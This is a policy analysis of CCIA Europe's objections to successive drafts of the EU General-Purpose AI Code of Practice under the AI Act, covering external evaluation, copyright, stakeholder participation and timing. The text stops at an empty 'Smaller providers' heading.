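# CCIA Europe's criticism of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, draft by draft

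## The Code, CCIA Europe and what it wanted before drafting began

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. From late 2024 to July 2025, CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of a technology trade association, argued that each draft of the Code and the final text went beyond the law's requirements. Its largest members then split over signing. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon and Google as signatories, while a Meta executive announced, in a post that Mondaq reproduced, that his company would not sign.

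### What the law requires and what signing changes

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The duties in that chapter apply to providers, the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market.

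Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets four duties for providers of GPAI models. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for finding and respecting rights reservations, which are statements by copyright holders forbidding text and data mining of their works. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic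 risk.

Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the total computation, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code. Article 55 gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

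None of this specifies what engineers should do day to day. EU product-safety laws usually leave such detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives three reasons why the co-legislators (the European Parliament and the Council) took another route here. AI safety was a young field, few companies had experience of managing such models, and the duties were to apply within twelve months, much sooner than the standards bodies could finish their work. Article 56 therefore required the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August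 2025.

A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies. This protects it less than following a harmonised standard would, because only a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming the company has met its obligations. Legal commentary has sometimes blurred the difference, and the Mondaq article wrongly states that signatories receive a presumption of compliance. The European Union confirmed the difference in July 2026 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, whose recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

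Signatories do get easier supervision. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and it allows them to withdraw at any time. It also said that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

A provider that does not sign must still meet every obligation in the two articles. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission expects the provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore still matters to companies that refuse to sign it, which partly explains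 why a trade association would spend most of a year fighting over the wording of a voluntary text.

### Who wrote the Code, and when

The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three worked on models with systemic risk: one on identifying and assessing risks, one on technical measures to reduce them, and one on providers' internal risk management and governance. The European Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants at the opening plenary, and the number passed 1,400 before the process ended. Providers also had their own workshops, where they could discuss directly whether proposed measures were feasible.

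| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for a finished Code (missed) |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines |

The experts drew on a public consultation and a workshop with providers for the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). At the time, the Commission still expected to present the final Code in May 2025. It was published almost ten weeks after the legal deadline, leaving providers a little over three weeks to read it and decide whether to sign before their duties began. Providers of models already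 on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The final text has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, which allows signatories to rely on it.

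### CCIA Europe and the study it commissioned

The parent organisation, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), dates from 1972 and has its main office in Washington. It describes itself as an international, not-for-profit trade association for communications and technology firms. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta are members, but the membership extends well beyond companies that train large models. Airbnb, for example, joined the European office's activities in March 2026 (CCIA Europe, 2026). Daniel Friedlaender, the head of CCIA Europe, and Boniface de Champris, its senior policy manager, spoke for the office as drafting began. They represented companies that would have to carry out whatever the Code contained. Those companies know the practical costs better than most participants in the drafting, and have an obvious interest in keeping them low.

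CCIA Europe began preparing its case before the working groups met. It commissioned a study from Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, and published it on 4 September 2024 with a short release, *Designing the AI Act Code of Practice* (CCIA Europe, 2024). The study, *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), is dated August 2024 and makes ten recommendations. CCIA Europe's later criticism of the drafts closely follows several of them.

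Signing the Code is voluntary. Padova and Thess argue that if it is unattractive, providers will rely on their own in-house compliance work instead and the Code will fail. They therefore want an "effective incentive" to take part. Their evidence is the EU's mixed record with earlier codes. A Commission assessment found that the 2018 code on disinformation had produced positive results, but codes under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had fared badly. Six years after that law took effect, regulators had approved only two transnational codes and six national ones. Padova and Thess cite legal observers who blame the cost and a "tortuous" approval process. The comparison supports their worry about procedure, but it is less useful for judging how strict a code can be before companies refuse to sign, because the privacy codes stalled before approval.

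The recommendation on content that mattered most later was that the Code should not create obligations "that go beyond the letter and the scope" of the Act. Padova and Thess regard the Act's obligations for GPAI providers as "extremely vague", and they want the Code to concentrate on the most important and complex of them. But a code that never went past the letter of a vague law would only repeat it, and they concede that a very high-level text without concrete guidance would be of little practical use. A useful code therefore has to name specific measures that the Act does not. Throughout the dispute, the real disagreement was about when such a measure stops being a way to fulfil an existing duty and becomes a new one, and the phrase "letter and scope" does not settle that.

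They proposed setting the level of detail separately for each obligation, with providers closely involved. They gave two reasons for limiting detail. Providers work in different ways, so a very precise rule may prevent a company from choosing the method that suits it best. The technology also changes quickly, so precise rules soon go out of date, and frequent revision costs money and undermines legal certainty. They did want detail on systemic risk, and asked for a clear list of the areas the Code would cover, arguing that providers need to know what they are looking for.

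The study is more careful about copyright than the summaries of it. Padova and Thess accept that the Act obliges providers to have a copyright policy, and they list this among the obligations that the Code aims to address. They oppose a Code that interprets copyright law or judges whether a company has complied with it. Their example is recital 106, in the Act's preamble, which calls for providers to apply the policy wherever in the world they train their models. They consider it a hard legal question whether this is compatible with the Act's binding articles and EU copyright law, and they think the Code should leave that question alone. CCIA Europe's release made a broader claim, presenting "the EU copyright framework" as a topic outside the Act's scope. That claim is difficult to defend, because Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law and Article 56 directs the AI Office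 to see that codes cover Article 53. The drafters could hardly describe such a policy without discussing what it has to achieve.

The study gives less space to trade secrets, recommending their protection alongside proportionality, procedural safeguards and measures to keep models secure. Article 53 of the Act already preserves trade secrets when a provider informs companies that build on its model, and it requires authorities to keep whatever they receive confidential. The recommendation was therefore that the Code should not weaken existing protections. The study also recommends alignment with international texts such as the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. This is consistent with Article 56, which calls for codes to take "international approaches" into account.

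### The October 2024 roundtable

On 16 October 2024, six weeks after releasing the study, CCIA Europe hosted a discussion of the Code among AI companies, academics, civil society groups, governments and EU institutions. Padova spoke there, and CCIA Europe published his warnings the next day in *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024). He objected that providers were a small minority of the participants and cautioned the AI Office against handing its core responsibilities to outside consultants. His other two warnings concerned what the Code might contain.

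He said that discussions outside the Act's scope could distract the drafters, and gave copyright law and internal risk management as examples. Risk management was a new example, and a weaker one than copyright, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Article 56 expressly lists "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing those risks among the things a code should cover. A company can hardly do this work without some internal process. The AI Office had already given the subject to one of its four working groups. The topic was plainly within the drafters' task, though how far the Code should prescribe a company's internal organisation was open to argument.

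The warning about third-party audits was better founded. In these audits, people independent of the provider examine its model or practices. Padova noted that the AI Office had mentioned them in recent consultations, and said the Act never requires them. Article 55 obliges providers to evaluate their models but does not say that an outsider must do it. Of all the points CCIA Europe raised before drafting began, this one best fitted its general complaint, because it concerned a specific and possibly expensive measure with no express basis in the article that the Code was supposed to put into practice.

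The association's own officials kept to broader themes that day. De Champris stressed the tight deadline and developers' need for legal certainty, and Friedlaender called the Code "a make-or-break moment for AI innovation in Europe". The first draft was still four weeks away, so CCIA Europe's objections on copyright and outside audits cannot have begun as reactions to the independent experts' work. The AI Office's consultation had, however, given the association some warning of what might come.

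## What CCIA Europe said about each draft

CCIA Europe does not appear to have issued a statement on 14 November 2024, when the first draft came out. Five days later it posted *EU AI Act Implementation* (2024), a page of video interviews from its roundtable series. Padova, Friedlaender and de Champris each had a video, as did Nicolas Moes, head of the civil society organisation The Future Society, who wanted diverse voices in the drafting. De Champris spoke of a unique opportunity for stakeholders to shape the Code. The page contains no criticism of the draft.

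### The first and second drafts

CCIA Europe complained that the first draft contained measures the co-legislators had "explicitly rejected" when they negotiated the AI Act, and others far outside the Act's scope. The criticism appeared in *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an article on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project. The article is undated, but it gives mid-December as the expected date of the second draft, which places it in late November or early December 2024.

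CCIA Europe gave two examples of rejected measures. One was mandatory third-party assessment of models. CCIA Europe argued that providers should decide whether and when to involve outsiders, because they have the expertise in-house and very few outside bodies could do the work in time. The other was simpler compliance for small firms and start-ups, which *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) had proposed. CCIA Europe replied that the Act is meant to make models safe "across the board". It also said that the disclosure requirements would expose trade secrets and make models less secure. On copyright, it wanted the drafters to delete every measure that went further than existing rules. It wrote that the Code should be a compliance tool and not "an undemocratic vehicle to circumvent the legislative process".

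CCIA Europe's demands in the article were more moderate than that phrase. It wanted more time between drafts, more say for developers, safeguards for sensitive data, and closer involvement by the AI Board and Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). It thought the process could still be rescued.

CCIA Europe responded to the second draft on the day of publication, 19 December 2024, with a release headed *EU's GPAI Code* (2024). Most of the release repeated the blog article's objections to the two rejected ideas, the treatment of copyright and trade secrets, and the haste of the process. It also repeated the charge of an "undemocratic vehicle", this time one that "overturns the AI Act's legislative process". The article had warned that a poor process would discourage companies from signing, but De Champris now went further, saying that adherence was "seriously at risk without major improvements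 in the next draft". CCIA Europe also addressed its appeal to the Commission instead of the AI Board and MEPs, urging it to "take control of the process and fix it", although the Commission had given the drafting to independent experts.

De Champris also called it "perplexing" that the second draft fell short of the first in critical areas, but he did not name them. Every objection in the release to the draft's content had already appeared in the article on the first draft, so readers cannot tell from the release what had got worse.

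### The third draft

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. Cynthia Kroet of Euronews reported De Champris's reaction the next day in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. He told her he saw in the draft "limited progress from its highly problematic predecessor" but said that serious issues remained, including "burdensome external risk assessments" and copyright and transparency obligations that would threaten trade secrets. He did not repeat the earlier complaint that the process was undemocratic.

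Other industry groups were slightly more positive. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, told Kroet that the draft seemed "somewhat improved", though it too objected to mandatory third-party assessment. In April, fifteen digital associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), a letter that CCIA Europe did not sign. Publishers and rights groups thought the draft had moved too far in AI companies' favour. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, asked whether no code might be better than this one.

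CCIA Europe's full response came in a second blog article, *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*. It is also undated, but its author looked ahead to the Code's adoption "this May", so it belongs to the spring of 2025. This was the most specific of CCIA Europe's texts. It listed measures that it said had "no legal basis in the AI Act":

- new definitions of "open source";
- protocols for rights reservations that rightsholders could impose without involving AI developers;
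- an EU process for standardising those protocols, which might leave Europe with its own permanent regional standard;
- duties during a model's development, although many models never reach the market;
- mandatory external assessments;
- detailed instructions on setting up model-evaluation teams;
- a requirement that evaluations consider how a model will work inside larger systems, which providers often cannot see.

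In the article, CCIA Europe also complained that parts of the draft were vague. It wanted the Code to state that it does not apply outside the EU and that its transparency duties do not override trade secrets. It objected to a requirement that providers give undefined "additional information" to companies building on their models. It also argued that nobody could reasonably assess a risk as broad as "harmful manipulation" by looking at the model alone, unless the Code tied the risk to specific capabilities. CCIA Europe considered the draft's new concept of a "safely derived model" positive in principle, provided it matched the Commission's upcoming guidelines.

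On 26 May 2025, CCIA Europe and nine other associations signed *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), a joint statement published by EuroISPA, the European association of internet service providers. They called the Code a potentially "valuable tool" and asked for a final text that was "significantly simpler, less prescriptive". Their objections covered third parties in risk assessment, complicated reporting duties, the unclear effect on companies further down the supply chain, and "some copyright measures". Objecting to only "some" of the copyright measures was a retreat from the position of late 2024, but ten organisations had to agree on the text, so it may not reflect what CCIA Europe would have written alone.

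### The call for a pause and the final text

In June, CCIA Europe shifted its focus from the Code's wording to when the AI Act would apply. In a 26 June release, *AI Act* (2025), it urged EU heads of government, who were meeting in Brussels that day, to "stop the clock" on the Act until all the missing guidance was ready. Friedlaender said Europe could not lead on AI while holding itself back.

The Commission gave mixed signals about timing. On 3 July a spokesperson said the AI Board was considering the end of 2025 for implementing the Code, according to Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025). A day later another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any delay to the law itself, telling reporters "There is no stop the clock," according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation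 timeline*.

The final Code came out six days later, on 10 July, and de Champris responded the same day in a statement also headed *AI Act* (2025). He conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures "for greater clarity", but still called them overly prescriptive and disproportionate, giving external evaluations as his example. His main complaint was the copyright section, which he said "has worsened", with new measures on handling complaints, on search engines and on developing new opt-out mechanisms. He also said that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign, that the AI Office's guidelines were still missing, and that companies needed more time. He did not say whether CCIA Europe's members should sign.

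At least one of these points may not be "new". In its spring article, CCIA Europe had already objected to an unclear process for agreeing on rights-reservation protocols, which looks like the same subject as the "vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms" it criticized in July.

The table shows which objections CCIA Europe raised in its own texts and remarks at each stage. It leaves out the joint statement and the call for a pause.

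| Objection | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory external evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat to trade secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lighter treatment of smaller companies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Too few providers among participants | Yes | No | No | No |
| Too little time to comment on or revise drafts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
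| Safety measures too prescriptive | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatories worse off than non-signatories | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing Commission guidelines | No | No | Yes | Yes |

External evaluation and copyright appear in all four columns, and Padova had raised both before drafting began. Until the spring, CCIA Europe said that the co-legislators had rejected external evaluation, which would make it illegitimate however the drafters worded it. In July, de Champris instead used it as an example of a disproportionate measure and did not repeat the claim that the co-legislators had rejected it. This objection is milder because drafters can meet it by narrowing the measure.

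CCIA Europe also changed the standard it used to judge the texts. In December de Champris said the second draft was worse than the first, and in March he said the third was slightly better than the second. The spring article then said that "comparing drafts isn't relevant" because the only benchmark was the AI Act. By July he was comparing versions again, saying that the safety chapter was clearer and the copyright section worse.

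The spring position is reasonable taken alone, because a measure can improve from one draft to the next and still exceed the law. It was also convenient for CCIA Europe, whose spring article did not say that the text had moved in its members' direction. Large technology companies had asked for several of the changes in the third draft, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. Due diligence on the copyright status of third-party datasets became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the list of risks that providers must assess to a list of risks they might consider, after Google and Microsoft had requested this in identical wording.

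### Whether providers had too little say

In October 2024 CCIA Europe said providers made up 5% of the participants admitted to the drafting. In its article on the first draft, it put the figure at 4%, without explaining the change or how it had counted. With about 1,000 participants, the two figures mean roughly 50 and 40, and either is plausible. Counting organisations gives a higher share. Corporate Europe Observatory put the number of organisations approached at nearly 400, and its figures imply that a little over thirty, or about 8%, were on the list for the provider workshops.

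CCIA Europe argued that a drafting process with so few providers risked contradicting the Act, because under Article 56(3) providers should "participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while others only "may support" the process. The difference in wording does suggest that the co-legislators intended a closer role for providers. But the article says only that the AI Office "may invite" providers to take part, and it extends the same invitation to national authorities. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), likewise describes stakeholder participation as something the AI Office may encourage. The article also sets no share of seats, so the proportion of providers in the plenary could not by itself breach it.

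The share of participants was also a poor measure of influence, because the independent experts wrote the text and participants did not vote on it. Providers also had their own workshops with the AI Office, which other participants did not. The first was on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a week after CCIA Europe's roundtable and three weeks before the first draft. After more workshops, the European Commission confirmed in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that the experts had considered what providers said there, and it planned another round for January.

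A report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which Euronews (2025) covered on 30 April, described the drafting process from civil society's perspective, drawing on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The companies invited to the provider workshops reportedly included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, all CCIA members. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In the larger meetings, they could not unmute themselves, but they submitted questions through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office would normally take the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, one participant recalled, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but the report's sources said it never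 did.

These campaigners have a clear view of the technology industry, and many of their sources are anonymous. But the workshops are not in dispute, and they badly weaken the claim that providers were at a disadvantage. Google made the same claim privately in January 2025, when it told the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.

The imbalance seems to have grown towards the end. On 30 June 2025, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving "privileged access" to a few leading American companies. A group of MEPs then complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while nobody had consulted Parliament, according to the privacy association's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had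 helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions". By then, CCIA Europe had stopped complaining about its members' share of the seats.

Padova had warned about relying on outside consultants. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants in June 2025, but their concern was that the firms had commercial ties to model providers. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings, handled communications and summarised written comments. Summarising comments could affect what the experts noticed, but it is quite different from writing the Code.

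### Time and missing guidance

The complaints about time were stronger. CCIA Europe said that stakeholders had only ten days to comment on the first draft. The comment period ran from 14 November to noon on 28 November, which is two calendar weeks, or ten working days, so the figure is fair if it means working days. CCIA Europe's claim that the experts revised the text "within two weeks" is less accurate. This was a sensible forecast in the blog article, when the next draft was due in mid-December, but by the time CCIA Europe repeated it on 19 December, the revision had taken three weeks.

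Three weeks was still very little time for 354 written submissions. Oliver and colleagues had admitted that there was "insufficient time" to produce detailed proposals for the first draft. Groups whose aims were opposed to CCIA Europe's were also short of time. The European Writers' Council, which wanted stricter copyright rules, complained privately to the Commission about a "rushed procedure". Short deadlines probably hurt such groups more than they hurt Google or Meta, since many of the groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

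The timetable then allowed more time. Participants had 27 days to comment on the second draft, although these included the Christmas holidays, as CCIA Europe had feared. The experts took almost eight weeks to revise it, about three weeks longer than planned. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft, and the final text appeared more than fourteen weeks after comments closed. The experts had also presented their work to the AI Board and to MEPs before the second draft appeared, which partly met the request in the blog article.

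CCIA Europe also complained about this extra time. De Champris began his July statement with "months of major delays and missed deadlines". The date on which the law applied stayed fixed, so more time spent improving the Code left companies less time to study it. The two complaints are compatible only if that date could move too, and CCIA Europe did not ask for that in its December release.

CCIA Europe was right about the missing guidelines. They were meant to settle basic matters, such as which models count as general-purpose and when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission had promised them only "in due time" in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They were still missing on 10 July and came out on 18 July, fifteen days before the obligations began to apply. The Commission published the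 template for summarising training data on 24 July, which left nine days. Companies needed both documents to decide whether to sign, and two weeks gave them little time to work out whether the law applied to them.

This did not mean the whole Act had to be delayed. CCIA Europe's June request covered every part of the law for which standards or guidance were late, but the gap for GPAI providers closed within a month, and the Commission could not fine them for another year. A short extension for the GPAI duties alone would have solved the problem CCIA Europe identified. Its July request for a "fair compliance window" was closer to that than its call to stop the clock.

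## Whether the Code went beyond the AI Act

CCIA Europe's main argument was that the Code should not contain certain measures because they do not appear in the AI Act. It was often right that the measures are not in the Act, which anyone can check against the text. Whether the Code should contain them depends on how far a voluntary code may go in adding detail to a general duty, but CCIA Europe tended to treat their absence from the Act as settling the question.

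### What a voluntary code may add

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name any, so a code has to choose them. The absence of a measure from the Act is therefore weak evidence that the Code went beyond it.

An official description nevertheless presents the Code as guidance on existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. But in December 2024, *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, described the first draft as introducing "new obligations not included in the AI Act".

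The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a fuller case for overreach in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), an article on the third draft. He argued that the Code exists to clarify the Act's duties, and that the Commission could give it effect only through an implementing act, which under EU case law cannot change or add to the law it implements. He left aside whether the draft's measures were reasonable.

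Two of Ebers's premises were wrong. He assumed that following the Code would give companies a presumption of conformity, but only harmonised standards do that. He also assumed that signatories could not rely on the Code without an implementing act from the Commission. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate under a different procedure in Article 56, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Ebers's practical point is still valid. He expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act, which would also affect companies that refuse to sign.

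The adequacy assessment does not settle whether the Code went beyond the AI Act. Article 56 directs the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but a code could cover every duty and still add others. The AI Office had also organised the drafting, which makes it an awkward judge of the result. A court ruling seems unlikely, because a company that thinks the Code unlawful can decline to sign it.

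Several critics thought the problem was what the Code left out. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had read "systemic risk" too narrowly and so excluded risks to fundamental rights that the Act recognises. The draft made assessing privacy risks optional and dropped environmental risk. Seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text still names only four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. Providers determine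 whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether each disputed measure carries out a duty in Article 53 or 55, and whether it removes a choice that the co-legislators left to providers.

### External evaluation

External evaluation is the hardest of the disputed measures to defend on the Act's wording, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. Recital 114 does refer to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", but recitals help courts interpret a law and cannot create duties by themselves.

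CCIA Europe could make a good argument from the Act's reference to internal "or" external testing. If internal testing is enough to satisfy the Act, a code that also requires external testing makes an optional method mandatory. Ebers also concluded that the Act does not require external testing.

Other EU laws support the same conclusion, although advocates of external evaluation cite them against it. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) note that the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo external scrutiny every year, and they ask how AI models can be exempt when syringes and boilers are not. This is a strong policy argument, but it weakens their case as a reading of the AI Act, because legislators wrote the outside audit for platforms into the Digital Services Act itself.

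The better legal reply rests on the words "as appropriate". They imply that some circumstances call for outside testing, and a code can reasonably specify those circumstances for the most capable models. The case for outside testing is that evaluators have a lot of freedom in choosing their methods, so a company testing its own model has room to produce a convenient result. Soder and Oueslati compare internal testing to letting providers write and grade their own exams.

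CCIA Europe's claim that the co-legislators "explicitly rejected" mandatory external assessment is harder to confirm. The Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for GPAI models, and negotiators settled the final ones in closed talks that left no public record. Parliament's June 2023 position mentioned independent experts, but only as an example of how developers might assess their models. That wording did not reach the final articles, though Recital 114 kept external testing as a possibility. This is consistent with negotiators considering a mandate and dropping it, but does not show that they explicitly rejected one. CCIA Europe cited no vote or amendment in its December release or its spring article.

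The measure on external assessment changed a good deal between November and July. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. CCIA Europe objected to mandatory assessment again when the second draft appeared. In the third draft, Commitment II.11 required providers to obtain external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. Measure II.11.1 applied before a model's release and Measure II.11.2 afterwards. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, the think-tank researcher Küsters nonetheless considered the role of external evaluations unclear.

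The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is narrower. With two exceptions, it requires outsiders to evaluate the model before release, but it no longer requires them to assess systemic risk as a whole.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The earlier model must have gone through the full risk process or have been on the market before the chapter came out. This should help with smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, but it will rarely help with a new flagship, which companies usually release because it is more capable.

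The other exception applies when a provider looks for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. The provider has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Soder and Oueslati had proposed an exemption after a search of the same length, four weeks. The exception largely answers CCIA Europe's objection that too few outside bodies could do the work in time.

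After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. Recital 114 mentions monitoring after release and cooperation with others in the AI value chain, but nothing this specific. The access requirement is further from the Act's text than testing before release is, although de Champris did not single it out in July.

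CCIA Europe is right that the Act does not require companies to use outside evaluators and that the Code adds this requirement for signatories. But saying the measure has "no legal basis" is too strong, because it serves the Act's duty to evaluate and has some support in Recital 114. Companies that do not sign can still try to show that internal testing is enough. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, reacted to the final Code more mildly than CCIA Europe did.

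The complaint that the safety measures were too prescriptive is partly a matter of taste. The number of commitments fell from eighteen in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to twelve in the final text. The safety chapter still lists qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but presents both as indications. It also addresses one of CCIA Europe's practical objections. When providers test how a model will behave inside larger systems, they need to consider existing integrations only if they know about them.

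CCIA Europe's objection to duties during a model's development was weaker, because Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. But the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so it was fair to ask how early the duties should start.

### Copyright

Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy that identifies and respects rights reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". In July, de Champris listed three copyright measures as new and outside the Act's remit. The first draft had already covered all three subjects, and the final Copyright chapter makes only one of them fully binding.

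| Subject | First draft | Final chapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints from rightsholders | Provide a contact point and handle complaints | Binding |
| Search engines | Ensure that blocking AI crawlers does not make a site harder to find | Encouraged |
| New opt-out methods | Join good-faith talks on technical standards | Joining talks encouraged, following agreed protocols binding |

CCIA Europe's best argument against the complaints procedure is that a copyright policy is an internal document, and the procedure gives outsiders a way to use it against the company. But the procedure is a modest way of carrying out an existing duty, since a provider that promises to respect opt-outs needs some way of learning when it has failed. Gustavo Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) lists the contact point and the complaints mechanism among the policy's required contents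 and does not suggest that they exceed the Act.

The search-engine provision is much further from Article 53. It responds to a real concern, since publishers may fear that blocking a company's AI crawler will reduce their traffic from the same company's search engine. But a site's place in a search index is separate from whether a developer complied with copyright law when training a model. CCIA Europe had a good argument about scope, but de Champris spoke of "specific requirements for search engines", while the final chapter only encourages companies to act.

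The opt-out provision has the firmest basis in the Act, which calls for state-of-the-art technology. Signatories must follow robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website, and other suitable machine-readable protocols. In the spring, CCIA Europe had objected that rightsholders could impose new protocols unilaterally. Under the final chapter, signatories must follow a protocol that no standards body has adopted only if it is technically workable, widely used, and generally agreed in talks that include AI providers, which removes most of the objection. The chapter left the organisation of those talks for later, so "vague" was a fair description in July.

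Whether the copyright section had "worsened" for providers depends on the measure. Ebers had criticised two other measures in the third draft. One, which the final chapter dropped, called for reasonable efforts to find out whether a crawler that obeyed robots.txt had collected the protected content in a dataset. The other called for reasonable steps to reduce the risk that products built on a model would repeatedly generate infringing content. The final wording is firmer, since signatories must put appropriate technical safeguards in place. De Champris therefore had some grounds for his complaint, though not in the three examples he chose.

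Rightsholders wanted the Code to move in the opposite direction, and Euronews had reported their dissatisfaction with the third draft. Removing the check on crawled datasets made the final text worse for them on that point, because developers can benefit from data that others crawled despite an opt-out.

### Smaller providers

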